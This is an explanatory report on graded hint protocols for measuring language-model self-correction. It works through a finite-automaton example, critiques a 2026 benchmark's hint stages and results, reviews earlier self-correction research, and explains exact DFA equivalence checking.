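# Graded hint protocols for measuring whether language models can correct their own errors

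## What graded hints are and what they are meant to reveal

A graded hint protocol measures how much help a language model needs to correct a wrong answer. The model first tries a problem without help. After each wrong answer, it gets a more revealing hint and another attempt, until it answers correctly or the hints run out. Researchers use the number of hints it needed as a clue to why it first failed. The method comes from educational testing, where psychologists were giving children graded hints by the 1980s.

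Take a small design problem. A model must describe a machine that reads strings of `a`s and `b`s one letter at a time. The machine should accept a string if it starts with `b` and contains an `a`, or if it starts with `a` and contains `bb`, and should reject everything else. Suppose the model's machine skips any `b`s at the front and then, from the first `a` onwards, waits for `bb`. It handles `abb` correctly, but it rejects `ba`, which it ought to accept. Someone who wants to help could offer any of these hints:

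- "Your machine rejects `ba`, and it should accept it."
- "The mistake is in what your machine does when the first letter is `b`."
- "Your machine forgets that the string began with `b`. Send a first `b` to a new state that waits for an `a` and then accepts whatever follows."

The string `ba` is a counterexample, a specific input on which the model's answer behaves wrongly. The remark about the first letter is an error-location hint, which shows where the error is without giving the correct content. The longest hint is an explicit disclosure, which states what the error is. This one is the strongest form because it also gives the correction. A model could build the right machine by copying from the hint, a risk called answer leakage.

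A hint stage consists of a hint and the attempt that follows it. The hints rely on a checker, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct and, where possible, produces counterexamples. For this problem, the checker could be a program that runs the model's machine and a correct machine on the same strings and reports any string on which they differ. It has to test strings beyond those in the hint, because a model given `ba` as a hint might add a special route that accepts `ba` and nothing longer, so that `baa` and `bab` still fail. A revision like this, which fixes the cases named in a hint but leaves the underlying error in place, is called a local patch.

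A protocol also needs a control condition, such as a no-hint retry, in which the model tries again without new information about the error. It also needs a way to count repairs at each stage. The stage share is the percentage of all initial failures that the model repairs at that stage, and the conditional repair rate is the percentage it repairs of the problems still unsolved on entering the stage. Suppose a model fails 100 problems, repairs 40 of them after counterexamples and another 30 after location hints. The location stage then has a stage share of 30% (30 of 100) and a conditional repair rate of 50% (30 of 60).

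### The running example: a language and its automaton

The machine in the example is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states, reads a string letter by letter, and accepts or rejects it. It has five parts: a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. On a string $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$, the machine starts in $s_0 = q_0$ and moves to $s_i = \delta(s_{i-1}, w_i)$ when it reads $w_i$. It accepts the string if the last state, $s_n$, is in $F$. The set of all strings it accepts is the language it recognises. A DFA's only memory is its current state, so it needs a separate state for each piece of information it must store about earlier letters.

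A regular expression describes the same kind of language as a pattern. Symbols side by side follow one another, $+$ means "or", and the star (the Kleene star) means any number of repetitions, including none. So $(a+b)^*$ matches every string of `a`s and `b`s, and $(a+ba)^*$ matches any sequence of the blocks `a` and `ba`. The design problem above is a plain-language version of an expression that Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, used in a three-stage hint test of language models:

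$$L = b^*a(a+ba)^*bb(a+b)^* \;+\; b^*bb^*a(a+b)^*$$

The right-hand half is easier to read. It matches one or more `b`s, then an `a`, then anything, so it covers every string that starts with `b` and contains an `a`.

In the left-hand half, if the opening $b^*$ contributes a `b`, the string starts with `b` and contains an `a`, so the right-hand half already covers it. The left-hand half adds new strings only when the opening $b^*$ is empty, which leaves $a(a+ba)^*bb(a+b)^*$. All of these strings start with `a` and contain `bb`. Conversely, any string that starts with `a` and contains `bb` has this form. If we cut it just before the first `bb`, the piece before the cut starts with `a`, contains no `bb`, and ends in `a`, since a final `b` would form an earlier `bb` with the letter after the cut. Every `b` in that piece is therefore followed by an `a`, so everything after its first letter splits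 into the blocks `a` and `ba` and matches $(a+ba)^*$.

Five states are enough to recognise L:

| State | What the machine has read so far | Next on `a` | Next on `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | nothing | A | B |
| B | only `b`s | Y | B |
| A | first letter `a`, no `bb`, last letter `a` | A | P |
| P | first letter `a`, no `bb`, last letter `b` | A | Y |
| Y (accepting) | enough to accept | Y | Y |

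On `ba`, the machine goes from S to B to Y and accepts. On `abb`, it passes through A and P to Y. On `aabab`, it visits A, A, P, A and P, and rejects because no two `b`s are adjacent. No smaller DFA works, since for any two of the five states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. For example, an `a` is enough to reach acceptance from B, but P needs a `b`.

The wrong machine from the opening lacks state B. On a first `b` it stays in S, so when an `a` arrives it has no record that the string began with `b`. It recognizes exactly the left-hand half of L, which makes it a plausible mistake for a model that works through the expression from left to right and stops early. This one missing state causes errors on infinitely many strings, namely all those that start with `b`, contain an `a`, and have no `bb` after the first `a`.

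### Four abilities, and the reading of the stages

To correct the machine without help, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault in the handling of a first `b`, and write a repair that works. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might test its machine on `ba`, see the failure, and blame the transitions out of P. Or it might find the right transition and then write a bad replacement. Repairing an answer with help is a fourth ability, and it is easier to show because the model needs fewer of the other three. Given a counterexample, the model doesn't have to notice the error itself. Given a location hint, it doesn't have to locate the fault either, and given a full disclosure, it has little to do beyond following instructions.

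Intrinsic self-correction is when a model corrects its own answer without any outside information, even that the answer is wrong. If the model is first given outside information about the error, this is called hint-assisted correction.

A graded hint protocol measures assisted correction, even at the first hint. The model receives a hint only after the checker has found an error, so any hint reveals that its answer was wrong. Even a bare "try again" can reveal this if the model has reason to think that the request only follows mistakes. Problems that the model solved at once never enter the hint stages, so the test cannot show whether the model would have kept its correct answers.

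Designers hope to learn why the model failed. Shelat and colleagues proposed that repair after counterexamples suggests the model misinterpreted the task. For example, it may have overlooked the right-hand half of L until `ba` made it reread the expression. Repair after a location hint suggests incomplete reasoning, where the model understood both halves but never worked out what must happen after a first `b`. Failure to repair the answer even after explicit disclosure suggests that the model cannot keep the whole answer consistent. Such a model might add state B as instructed but also route the `b` after a first `a` into it, so that the machine now accepts `aba`.

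This scheme has four possible outcomes but only three diagnoses, with no separate diagnosis for repair that comes only after explicit disclosure. The three diagnoses are hypotheses, and counting repairs at each stage is not enough to confirm them.

### Origins in testing and tutoring

An ordinary test measures what a child can do alone. Critics of conventional intelligence tests objected that these tests offer little practice or feedback beforehand, so a child who could do the task may fail because the instructions were unclear. The proposed remedy was dynamic assessment, in which the tester helps the child during the test and observes how much help the child needs. Campione and Brown (1985) presented one version, with some first data, in *Dynamic assessment*. The phrase "graded hints" belongs to the same line of work. *IRT Based Adaptive Hints to Scaffold Learning in Programming* traces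 it to Brown and Ferrara (1985) and Campione (1989), whose method gave the learner a series of hints.

The idea draws on an older theory from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn in a "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with a more capable partner. The gap between intrinsic and hint-assisted correction in a language model looks much the same. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* explains that a test of unaided performance does not always show a child's potential, and that graduated prompts can help show what kind of instruction the child needs. Dynamic testing often has a pre-test, a training phase and a post-test, so the examiner can see whether the help carried over. But a graded hint protocol ends with the repair of the problem at hand and has no post-test.

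Tutoring software took up hint sequences for a different purpose, to teach. AutoTutor, a tutoring system that predates language models, used a fixed order of moves: pump the student for more, hint, prompt, and finally assert the answer. A much finer scale appears in a programming tutor that Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes. Its ladder has eight rungs:

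- H0: encouragement that adds nothing new
- H1: the same problem in clearer terms
- H2: a pointer to the course material on the idea that the student needs
- H3: a question that steers the student towards the next step
- H4: a prose outline of the method, with no code
- H5: a worked solution to some other problem
- H6: pseudocode with gaps where the crucial lines belong
- H7: the complete program

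Ordinary program code, separate from the language model, sets a ceiling on this ladder at each turn. The code uses the student's record and not the student's messages, so a student cannot raise the ceiling by arguing. In general, students with a weaker record get a higher ceiling, and the full solution is available only if an instructor switches it on. The ladder therefore limits how much help a student can get, whereas a graded hint protocol for language models gives stronger and stronger hints, up to the strongest, if the model keeps failing. The lowest levels, H0 and H1, contain nothing about the student's particular error, so they are similar to a retry with no hint. A test whose first hint is a counterexample skips these levels.

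Answer leakage was a concern in tutoring too. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, had 18 openly available language models write sequences of hints for science questions and scored the hints on five measures, including leakage. They found a trade-off between how much information a hint adds and how much of the answer it gives away. Some leakage is tolerable in tutoring, but it is more of a problem in a test, because corrections made after the most effective hints are also the weakest evidence that a model can correct its own errors.

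### The dispute over unaided correction, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued over whether language models could correct their reasoning at all without outside feedback. The models they studied are long out of date, and the conclusions do not apply to current ones. The debate still matters here as history because it showed how much a model can gain just from being told it was wrong.

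Several papers had reported large gains from asking a model to review and revise its answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended if the first answer was right, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one. They ran the procedure with and without these "oracle" labels on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

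| Model and test | First answer | Revision with oracle label | Two rounds of revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

Every score rose with the label and fell without it. Some of the differences are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its gain there was four questions and its loss thirteen. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA was much larger. Huang and colleagues suggested that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request to find problems pushed the model towards one of them. On such a test, the label also rules out an option each time it marks an answer wrong. Without the label, GPT-3.5 kept its first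 answer on GSM8K about three quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it was more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They attributed this to the models' inability to properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, which is a failure of noticing, one of the four abilities.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which the model had to write text using every word in a list. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all the words, but the feedback did. When they put that requirement in the first prompt, the initial answers covered 81.8% of the words, and a round of self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%. The feedback had been clarifying the instructions. If a hint clarifies a badly worded problem, the resulting improvement could likewise be mistaken for self-correction. They then compared a debate among several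 copies of a model with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine answers each, the vote scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the debate 83.0%. Extra attempts can raise scores on their own, and every hint stage includes one.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that much of the disagreement came from mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with external information, and whether the final result is better than other methods would achieve. They found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves in general tasks with prompting alone, though some tasks suited self-correction unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. Correction worked with reliable external feedback,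 and large-scale training for the purpose also enabled it. They identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

Kamoi and colleagues classed methods that use the correct answers as unrealistic, because nobody has those answers in ordinary use. Hints written from a known solution fit that description. The objection nearly rules them out as a way to improve a model's output, but it matters less for a diagnostic test, which needs the correct answer for grading anyway. Still, a high repair rate shows how a model performs with help from someone who knows the answer, and a user without that help should not count on the same performance.

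*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted artificial errors into models' step-by-step reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models, including some without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they went. This is compatible with the earlier negative results, because an error planted halfway through a solution may be easier to spot than one the model produced itself and has already built a finished answer on.

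*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provided the broadest update, comparing correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark that draws roughly 100 problems from each of seven sets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.56% to 40.69%. The starting score is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally come with four options and guessing would score about 25%. A weak first prompt could account for part of the gain. RCI, a method whose earlier gains had depended on oracle labels, added only 0.54 points on GSM8K and lost 3.67 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion, a method designed to use external tools, lost 18.82 points on GSM8K without them and gained 3.41 with them.

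Tie and colleagues found that for models with special training in reasoning, added rounds of correction took a lot of time and brought little further benefit. DeepSeek-V3 stayed near its baseline on most tasks, which they attributed to the checking already built into the way it answers. If that is right, the wrong answers that reach a checker from such a model are mostly ones that this built-in checking has already missed.

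## The three-stage test on finite automata

The hint test that used L was a small part of a larger study, which Shelat and colleagues released in January 2026 and published that July in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They mainly wanted to know whether language models can reason about formal languages or only recall worked examples from their training data. To separate the two, they needed problems that were unlikely to be in that data. The hint test then reused the problems that each model got wrong.

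### The problems

The benchmark has three sets. Fifty questions cover factual knowledge of automata, and all three models answered every one correctly. Ninety "seen" problems ask for a DFA. They come from textbooks, university problem sets and other public sources, and their solutions are available online. Shelat and colleagues created the other 180 problems, which are "unseen" and also ask for a DFA, and searched Google, standard textbooks and code repositories for matches. They acknowledge that this search cannot rule out every overlap with the training data.

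They wrote 60 of the unseen problems by hand, mostly by combining conditions that textbooks rarely combine. For example, one textbook problem is to build a DFA that accepts strings whose third-to-last letter is `a`. The unseen variant requires that the fourth-to-last letter be `a` and that `bb` never come before an `a`. All three models solved the textbook problem and failed the variant. Gemini's machine for the variant accepted `aaa`, which is too short to have a fourth-to-last letter. Other hand-written problems describe the language through a story, such as a chess opening written as a string of moves.

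The other 120 problems came from a generator, and L is the worked example. The generator started with a random nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). Unlike a DFA, an NFA can have several next states for the same letter, or none, and it accepts a string if at least one path through the machine ends in an accepting state. The random NFAs had five to eight states, two or three of them accepting. The generator then converted each NFA into a regular expression, which was the problem shown to the model.

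To do this, write $X_i$ for the set of strings that can lead from the start to state $i$, and $\varepsilon$ for the empty string. The six-state NFA behind L gives six equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_0 &= \varepsilon + X_0 b \\
X_1 &= X_0 a + X_1 a + X_2 a \\
X_2 &= X_1 b \\
X_3 &= X_2 b + X_3 a + X_3 b \\
X_4 &= X_0 b + X_4 b \\
X_5 &= X_4 a + X_5 a + X_5 b
\end{aligned}
$$

A rule called Arden's theorem solves them. If $R = Q + RP$ and $P$ does not contain the empty string, then $R = QP^*$. The first equation has this form, with $Q = \varepsilon$ and $P = b$, so $X_0 = b^*$. Putting $X_1 b$ in place of $X_2$ turns the second equation into $X_1 = X_0 a + X_1(a + ba)$, so $X_1 = b^*a(a+ba)^*$. The same steps give the two accepting states:

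$$X_3 = b^*a(a+ba)^*bb(a+b)^* \qquad X_5 = b^*bb^*a(a+b)^*$$

These are the two halves of L. The derivation also explains why L looks awkward. Nobody would choose $b^*bb^*$ to describe "one or more `b`s", but the algebra produces it and no later step simplifies it. L needs only five states, so much of its difficulty for a reader lies in the notation. A model could fail on a problem like this by misreading the expression, even if it could easily build the machine from a plain description.

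### Two definitions of difficulty

Shelat and colleagues sorted the unseen problems into 41 easy, 65 medium and 74 hard ones. According to the main text, they classified generated problems by how deeply the expression is nested and by the size of its smallest DFA (up to 5 states for easy, 6 to 12 for medium and 13 or more for hard). They classified hand-written problems by the number of interacting conditions.

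The appendix has another method. It gives each generated expression a score,

$$1.5\,d + u + 0.5\,s + 0.2\,c + \ln(1 + \ell),$$

where $d$ is the greatest depth of nested brackets, $u$ the number of "or" signs, $s$ the number of stars, $c$ the number of places where one symbol directly follows another, and $\ell$ the length of the expression. The program then ranks the scores and cuts the list into thirds. Among the hand-written problems, the appendix puts the ones that tell a story in the hardest class.

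The two methods cannot both have produced the published counts, because splitting the 120 generated problems into thirds would put about 40 in each class, and the main text has 26 easy, 43 medium and 51 hard. The choice of method could change the class of L. It has five states, which makes it easy by size. Its score is about 13.4, roughly midway between the main text's examples of an easy expression (about 5.7) and a medium one (about 20.7), so its class by score would depend on the other expressions' scores. It is unclear which method produced the difficulty columns in the hint results, so comparisons between neighbouring classes need some caution.

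### Models and settings

The three models were GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning from xAI and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google. Shelat and colleagues ran them at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces random variation between runs, although they note that repeated calls can still give different answers. They allowed 4,000 tokens of output and 120 seconds per call. If a model didn't return a well-formed transition table, the script repeated the request, up to a fixed limit. Timeouts and answers that stayed malformed counted as failures, so some problems may have entered the hint stages with no incorrect machine for a hint to describe.

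The prompts asked for only the transition table and forbade explanations. Even the "chain-of-thought" prompt, which normally has a model write out its reasoning in steps, told the models to think internally and print none of it. Whether a model can do that depends on its settings. GPT-5.1's reasoning effort defaults to "none", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, and the model performs no reasoning at that level, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Shelat and colleagues recorded the reasoning control as "not exposed" for all three models, and their published script leaves it at the default.

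GPT-5.1 therefore probably had to write each transition table without any working, while the Grok model was the version built to reason first. This difference likely explains some of the gap between their scores. The lack of working also affects the hint stages, because the printed hint prompts allow only the corrected DFA as output, and a person would also struggle to fix a 13-state machine without scratch paper.

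A machine counted as correct if it passed an automatic check and an inspection by at least two reviewers who did not know which model had produced it. It did not need to have the fewest possible states. The automatic check compared the machine with the expression on every string of up to six letters and on 2,000 random longer ones, so it could miss an error that appears only on rare long strings.

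### Scores before any hint

In direct prompting, the model receives the problem and must return the machine at once. Shelat and colleagues also tried the chain-of-thought prompt, the same prompt with one worked example, and a "tree-of-thought" method that asks for the machine by four different construction techniques. These are the percentages of machines that were correct:

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1 | Gemini-2.5 |
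|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, direct | 84.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Unseen, direct | 20.67 | 59.12 | 29.33 |
| Unseen, chain-of-thought | 16.67 | 51.90 | 23.33 |
| Unseen, chain-of-thought with example | 19.33 | 55.87 | 28.10 |
| Unseen, tree-of-thought | 24.10 | timeouts | 54.00 |

Under direct prompting, accuracy was 30 to 64 percentage points lower on the unseen problems than on the seen ones. Shelat and colleagues took this as evidence that success on familiar problems mostly reflects memorisation. But the unseen problems also look harder. The seen set consists of standard exercises, such as "ends with `ab`" or "an even number of `a`s", while 74 of the 180 unseen problems are in the hardest class. Novelty and difficulty changed together, so the scores cannot be used to separate their effects. Even in the closely matched pair about third-to-last and fourth-to-last letters, the unseen problem adds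 a second condition.

With tree-of-thought prompting, Gemini's accuracy rose by 24.67 points over direct prompting, a gain equal to about a third of the problems it had failed. The prompts contained only instructions to build the machine by named methods, with no information about any mistake. Shelat and colleagues do not explain how they combined the results of four methods into one score. If any correct machine was enough, part of the gain comes from having four tries. Either way, Gemini could solve many of these problems without information about its errors, so a later success on them after a hint would be weak evidence that the hint was needed.

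Under direct prompting, GPT-5.1 failed about 79% of the unseen problems, Gemini 71% and Grok 41%, so each model entered the hint stages with a different set of problems. Grok's set was the smallest and may have contained a larger proportion of very hard problems, since Grok had already solved most of the easier ones.

### The hints as described and as printed

The main text describes three stages in general terms, and an appendix prints the prompts for L. They differ quite a lot.

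| Hint stage | Description in the main text | Content of the printed prompt for L |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Strings that the machine wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts, covering all major paths through the automaton | The machine rejects `ba`, `bba` and `baa`, which belong to L |
| Error location | The step that went wrong (interpretation, states or transitions), with a short description of the mistake | At least one transition does not fit the definition of L |
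| Explicit disclosure | The exact place and nature of the error, such as a missing transition | The machine does not fully capture $(a+ba)^*$ and wrongly accepts `aabab` |

The three strings in the first prompt are good counterexamples for the faulty machine from the start of this report, the one without state B, because it wrongly rejects all of them. But they all start with `b` and contain an `a`, so they test only the right-hand half of L. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep rejecting invalid strings but no example of one, so it has no string that the machine wrongly accepts.

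The second prompt gives much less help than its description suggests. Shelat and colleagues cite "Your DFA incorrectly simplifies the Kleene star constraint" as an example of a location hint, which would at least direct the model to the stars in the expression. The printed prompt for L mentions only an unspecified transition. Unless its start state or set of accepting states is wrong, an incorrect DFA must have a wrong transition somewhere, so the model learns hardly anything beyond the fact that its answer failed. The three strings in the first prompt are more informative because the model can trace each one through a machine. On L, the help therefore decreases at the second stage, although it is supposed to increase at every stage.

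The location hint for L probably helps the model less than its wording suggests. Shelat and colleagues report that every call was stateless, including the hint calls, so each prompt restated the problem from scratch. None of the printed prompts contains the machine that the model had built, and the second prompt doesn't repeat the three strings from the first. The model apparently never saw its earlier answer. At the second stage, it would have had only the definition of L, the news that some earlier machine was wrong, and a remark about a transition in a machine it could not see. It could only build a new machine, so the location stage for L is very close to a no-hint retry.

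Statelessness also changes what "correction" means in this test, because the model cannot see its faulty machine. It has to solve the whole problem again with a little more information, when it might otherwise have found the bad transition and changed it. The first prompt asks the model to "revise or reconstruct" the DFA, but without the old machine it can only reconstruct. This makes it hard to tell noticing, locating and repairing an error apart.

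The final prompt is closer to a location hint than to an explicit disclosure. It points to a part of the expression and gives one string, but the model has to find the faulty transition itself. In the five-state machine for L, the error is likely to be in the transition from P on `a`, which should lead back to A. A machine that stays in P instead treats the two separated `b`s in `aabab` as adjacent and accepts the string. Because the prompt reveals very little of the answer, a model that then produces a correct machine deserves substantial credit. Failure at this stage counts less against the model than it would after a full explanation of the error.

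The main text's example of a disclosure, "Missing transition: δ(q2, a) → q4 to handle aba", does name a transition. It helps only a model that can see which states q2 and q4 are. If the calls for other problems were like the printed ones, a hint in this form would have referred to states in a machine the model had never seen. Some prompts may have included the machine. The appendix prints hints only for L, and hints for other problems may have been more specific.

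### Results by stage

Shelat and colleagues reported the following percentages for the hint test:

| Model | Difficulty | First hint | Second hint | Final hint | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Easy | 60.13 | 15.50 | 24.37 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Medium | 10.13 | 16.10 | 36.17 | 37.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | Difficult | 30.76 | 15.38 | – | 53.86 |
| Grok-4.1 | Easy | 85.25 | 14.75 | – | – |
| Grok-4.1 | Medium | 39.20 | 27.67 | 13.33 | 19.80 |
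| Grok-4.1 | Difficult | 52.93 | 7.83 | – | 39.24 |
| Gemini-2.5 | Easy | 57.45 | 42.55 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5 | Medium | 49.13 | 12.47 | 12.37 | 26.03 |
| Gemini-2.5 | Difficult | 31.79 | 6.88 | 16.31 | 45.02 |

Each row adds up to 100, so each figure is a stage's percentage share of one difficulty class. A dash in the "final hint" column can mean two things. For Grok and Gemini on easy problems, it means no problems were left to test the hint on. For GPT-5.1 and Grok on difficult problems, many failures were left and the hint corrected none of them.

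The models eventually repaired all of their failures on easy problems, most of them after the first hint. Shelat and colleagues concluded that these failures come mainly from superficial misreadings. On medium problems, repairs were spread over all three stages, and between a fifth and two fifths of the failures remained after the last hint. On difficult problems, 39% to 54% remained. The researchers concluded that hints help models fix local misunderstandings but do not reliably help them correct a machine whose parts are inconsistent, and that the ability to recover falls quickly as problems become more complex.

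The last column supports the part about complexity, since every model's unsolved share rises from easy to medium and again from medium to difficult. The first-hint column is less orderly. After counterexamples, GPT-5.1 repaired 10.13% of its medium failures but 30.76% of its difficult ones, and Grok's share rose from 39.20% to 52.93%. If repair after counterexamples is a sign of a shallow misreading, a larger share of these two models' mistakes were shallow on difficult problems than on medium ones. That could be true if, for instance, long expressions are easier to misread, but the uncertain difficulty classes or chance could also explain the increase.

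Gemini's results on the easy problems are also puzzling under the intended reading of the stages. After the second hint, Gemini corrected all the remaining failures, which made up 42.55% of the total. The published prompts don't show how specific those hints were. If they gave as little information as the printed hint for L, Gemini fixed all of these machines with almost no new information, and the extra attempt explains most of the improvement. If they were more specific, the location hints may have worked very well.

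The claim about inconsistent machines rests mainly on other evidence. Shelat and colleagues examined more than 500 incorrect DFAs and identified six recurring problems, including ignoring Kleene stars, accepting strings outside the language, and dropping a condition when the expression combines it with another. In one case, a model at first correctly understood that strings must end in `ab` but then produced a machine for strings that end in `ba`. These examples show that such errors occur, but the analysis does not break the errors down by hint stage, so it is unknown whether the machines that were still wrong after all three hints were the inconsistent ones.

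### What the published results leave out

Readers cannot reliably convert the percentages back into numbers of problems, because Shelat and colleagues do not report how many failures there were in each row. Some of the figures cannot be simple proportions of the problems described. For example, 60.13% requires a group of at least 153 (92 of 153), but the benchmark has only 41 easy problems. Similarly, an overall score of 20.67% would be 37.2 of 180 problems. Averaging over several runs or over the two kinds of unseen problem might explain these figures, but the paper does not describe any averaging. Without the counts, readers cannot tell whether a difference of ten points represents two problems or twenty.

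The test also did not include a retry without a hint. The script repeated a call only when the output was malformed, not when the automaton was wrong, so the results do not show how many failures a retry alone would have fixed.

Shelat and colleagues list several limitations. They used fixed time and token budgets, and Grok often ran out of time under tree-of-thought prompting. They attribute this to practical constraints and do not take it as proof that Grok cannot reason. Their checker tests a sample of strings, which does not prove that two machines are equivalent. They did not tune prompts or models, and doing so might have improved performance. They also warn against extending the findings beyond regular languages. They think these limitations mostly affect how far the results generalise and leave the relative trends intact. That defence is reasonable for the drop between seen and unseen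 problems, where the gaps are very large. It is weaker for the hint results, because none of the listed limitations addresses the content of the hints, the missing machine or the lack of a control.

### The models since then

All three models are now old, and part of the test can no longer be repeated. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning now go to Grok 4.3 at low reasoning effort. The old name still works, so someone who reran the original script could test a different model without noticing. Google has restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and has since released several newer generations, up to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It also deprecated the temperature setting in July, so newer Gemini models may soon stop supporting the original settings.

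As of early December 2026, no newer results on these 180 problems and no rerun of the hint test appear to have been published. The scores therefore describe three models from 2025 and should not be used to judge current ones. GPT-5.1 could still be retested with a no-hint retry and the failed machine included in the prompt, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 1 April 2027.

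## Checking answers and choosing counterexamples

The checker determines which problems enter each hint stage, so its mistakes affect all the results. If it accepts a wrong machine, the model gets credit for a success or a repair that never happened. If it rejects a correct one, the model receives a hint about an error that does not exist.

Using language models to check answers is risky. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to judge proposed solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct solutions. Models have improved greatly since then. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, had five recent models judge individual claims from their own proofs. The models' verdicts matched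 those of an automatic solver 98.8% of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted. This risk is avoidable with automata, because a short program can compare two DFAs exactly.

### Comparing two automata exactly

Two faulty machines for L show how the comparison works. F1 is the four-state machine from the opening example, which lacks state B and loops on `b` in S. F2 has all five states, but P loops on `a` when it should return to A. F2 accepts every string that starts with `a` and has at least two `b`s, adjacent or not.

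The program runs the correct machine and the model's machine side by side on the same letters and keeps track of the pair of states they are in:

1. Put the pair of start states in a queue, with the empty string as the route to it.
2. Take the pair at the front of the queue. If one state accepts and the other rejects, stop and return the route. That string is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, follow each letter from both states. If this leads to a pair that has not come up before, add the pair to the back of the queue and record its route.
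4. If the queue runs out, the two machines accept exactly the same strings.

This is a breadth-first search, which deals with all shorter routes before any longer one, so the first disagreement it finds is on a shortest possible string. On F2 it goes as follows:

| Route | Correct machine | F2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | S | S | both reject |
| `a` | A | A | both reject |
| `b` | B | B | both reject |
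| `ab` | P | P | both reject |
| `ba` | Y | Y | both accept |
| `aba` | A | P | both reject |
| `abab` | P | Y | only F2 accepts |

The machines move to different states after reading `aba`, but both states are rejecting, so the error appears only after one more letter. The program has examined seven of the 25 possible state pairs. On F1 it stops sooner, at `ba`, with the correct machine in state Y and F1 in state A.

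The search will detect any error because it visits every pair of states that the two machines can reach on the same string. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) prove in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* that two DFAs are equivalent exactly when no reachable pair combines an accepting state with a non-accepting one.

A faster method, which John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published in 1971, skips many of the pairs. If state p has to match q, and q has to match r, then p has to match r, so the program need not check that pair. Each new match merges two groups of states, so machines with $m$ and $n$ states allow at most $m+n-1$ merges. The automatic grader in *FSM Builder* (2024), a tool for setting university exercises on automata, uses an optimised version to compare a student's machine with a reference solution. It gives full credit to any machine that accepts the right language.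 The version Almeida and colleagues give uses a stack and examines the newest pair first, so the first disagreement it finds may not be on a shortest string. A test designer who wants short counterexamples can grade with the fast method and run the breadth-first search only on the answers that fail.

Sometimes the correct answer exists only as a regular expression, and the checker has to convert it to a DFA first. This can take a lot of computation, because the smallest DFA for "the $k$th letter from the end is `a`" has $2^k$ states, though that is only 16 for the fourth-to-last letter. Notation is more likely to cause trouble. The $+$ in L means "one or more" in the pattern-matching tools of most programming languages, so someone who pasted `(a+ba)*` into such a tool would be checking answers against a different set of strings.

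### How long the shortest counterexample can be

If two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states accept different languages, they disagree on some string of at most $m+n-2$ letters. The proof sorts the two machines' $m+n$ states into groups.

Two states belong to the same group at level $k$ if no string of up to $k$ letters is accepted from one and rejected from the other. At level 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Neither group is empty, because if all the states of both machines accepted, or all rejected, the machines would be equivalent. Each further level may split groups but never merges them.

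If a level splits no groups, no later level does either. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) shows this by contradiction. Suppose that level $k+1$ has the same groups as level $k$, but that a string of $k+2$ letters separates two states, p and q, that are still together. The string's first letter takes p and q to two states that the remaining $k+1$ letters separate. Since levels $k$ and $k+1$ have the same groups, some string of at most $k$ letters also separates those two states. Adding the first letter to the front of that string gives a string of at most $k+1$ letters that separates p from q, which contradicts their being together at level $k+1$.

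The number of groups therefore starts at two and grows by at least one per level until it stops growing permanently. It can never exceed $m+n$, so it stops growing by level $m+n-2$. If the two start states ever land in different groups, they do so by that level, so some string of at most $m+n-2$ letters distinguishes the machines.

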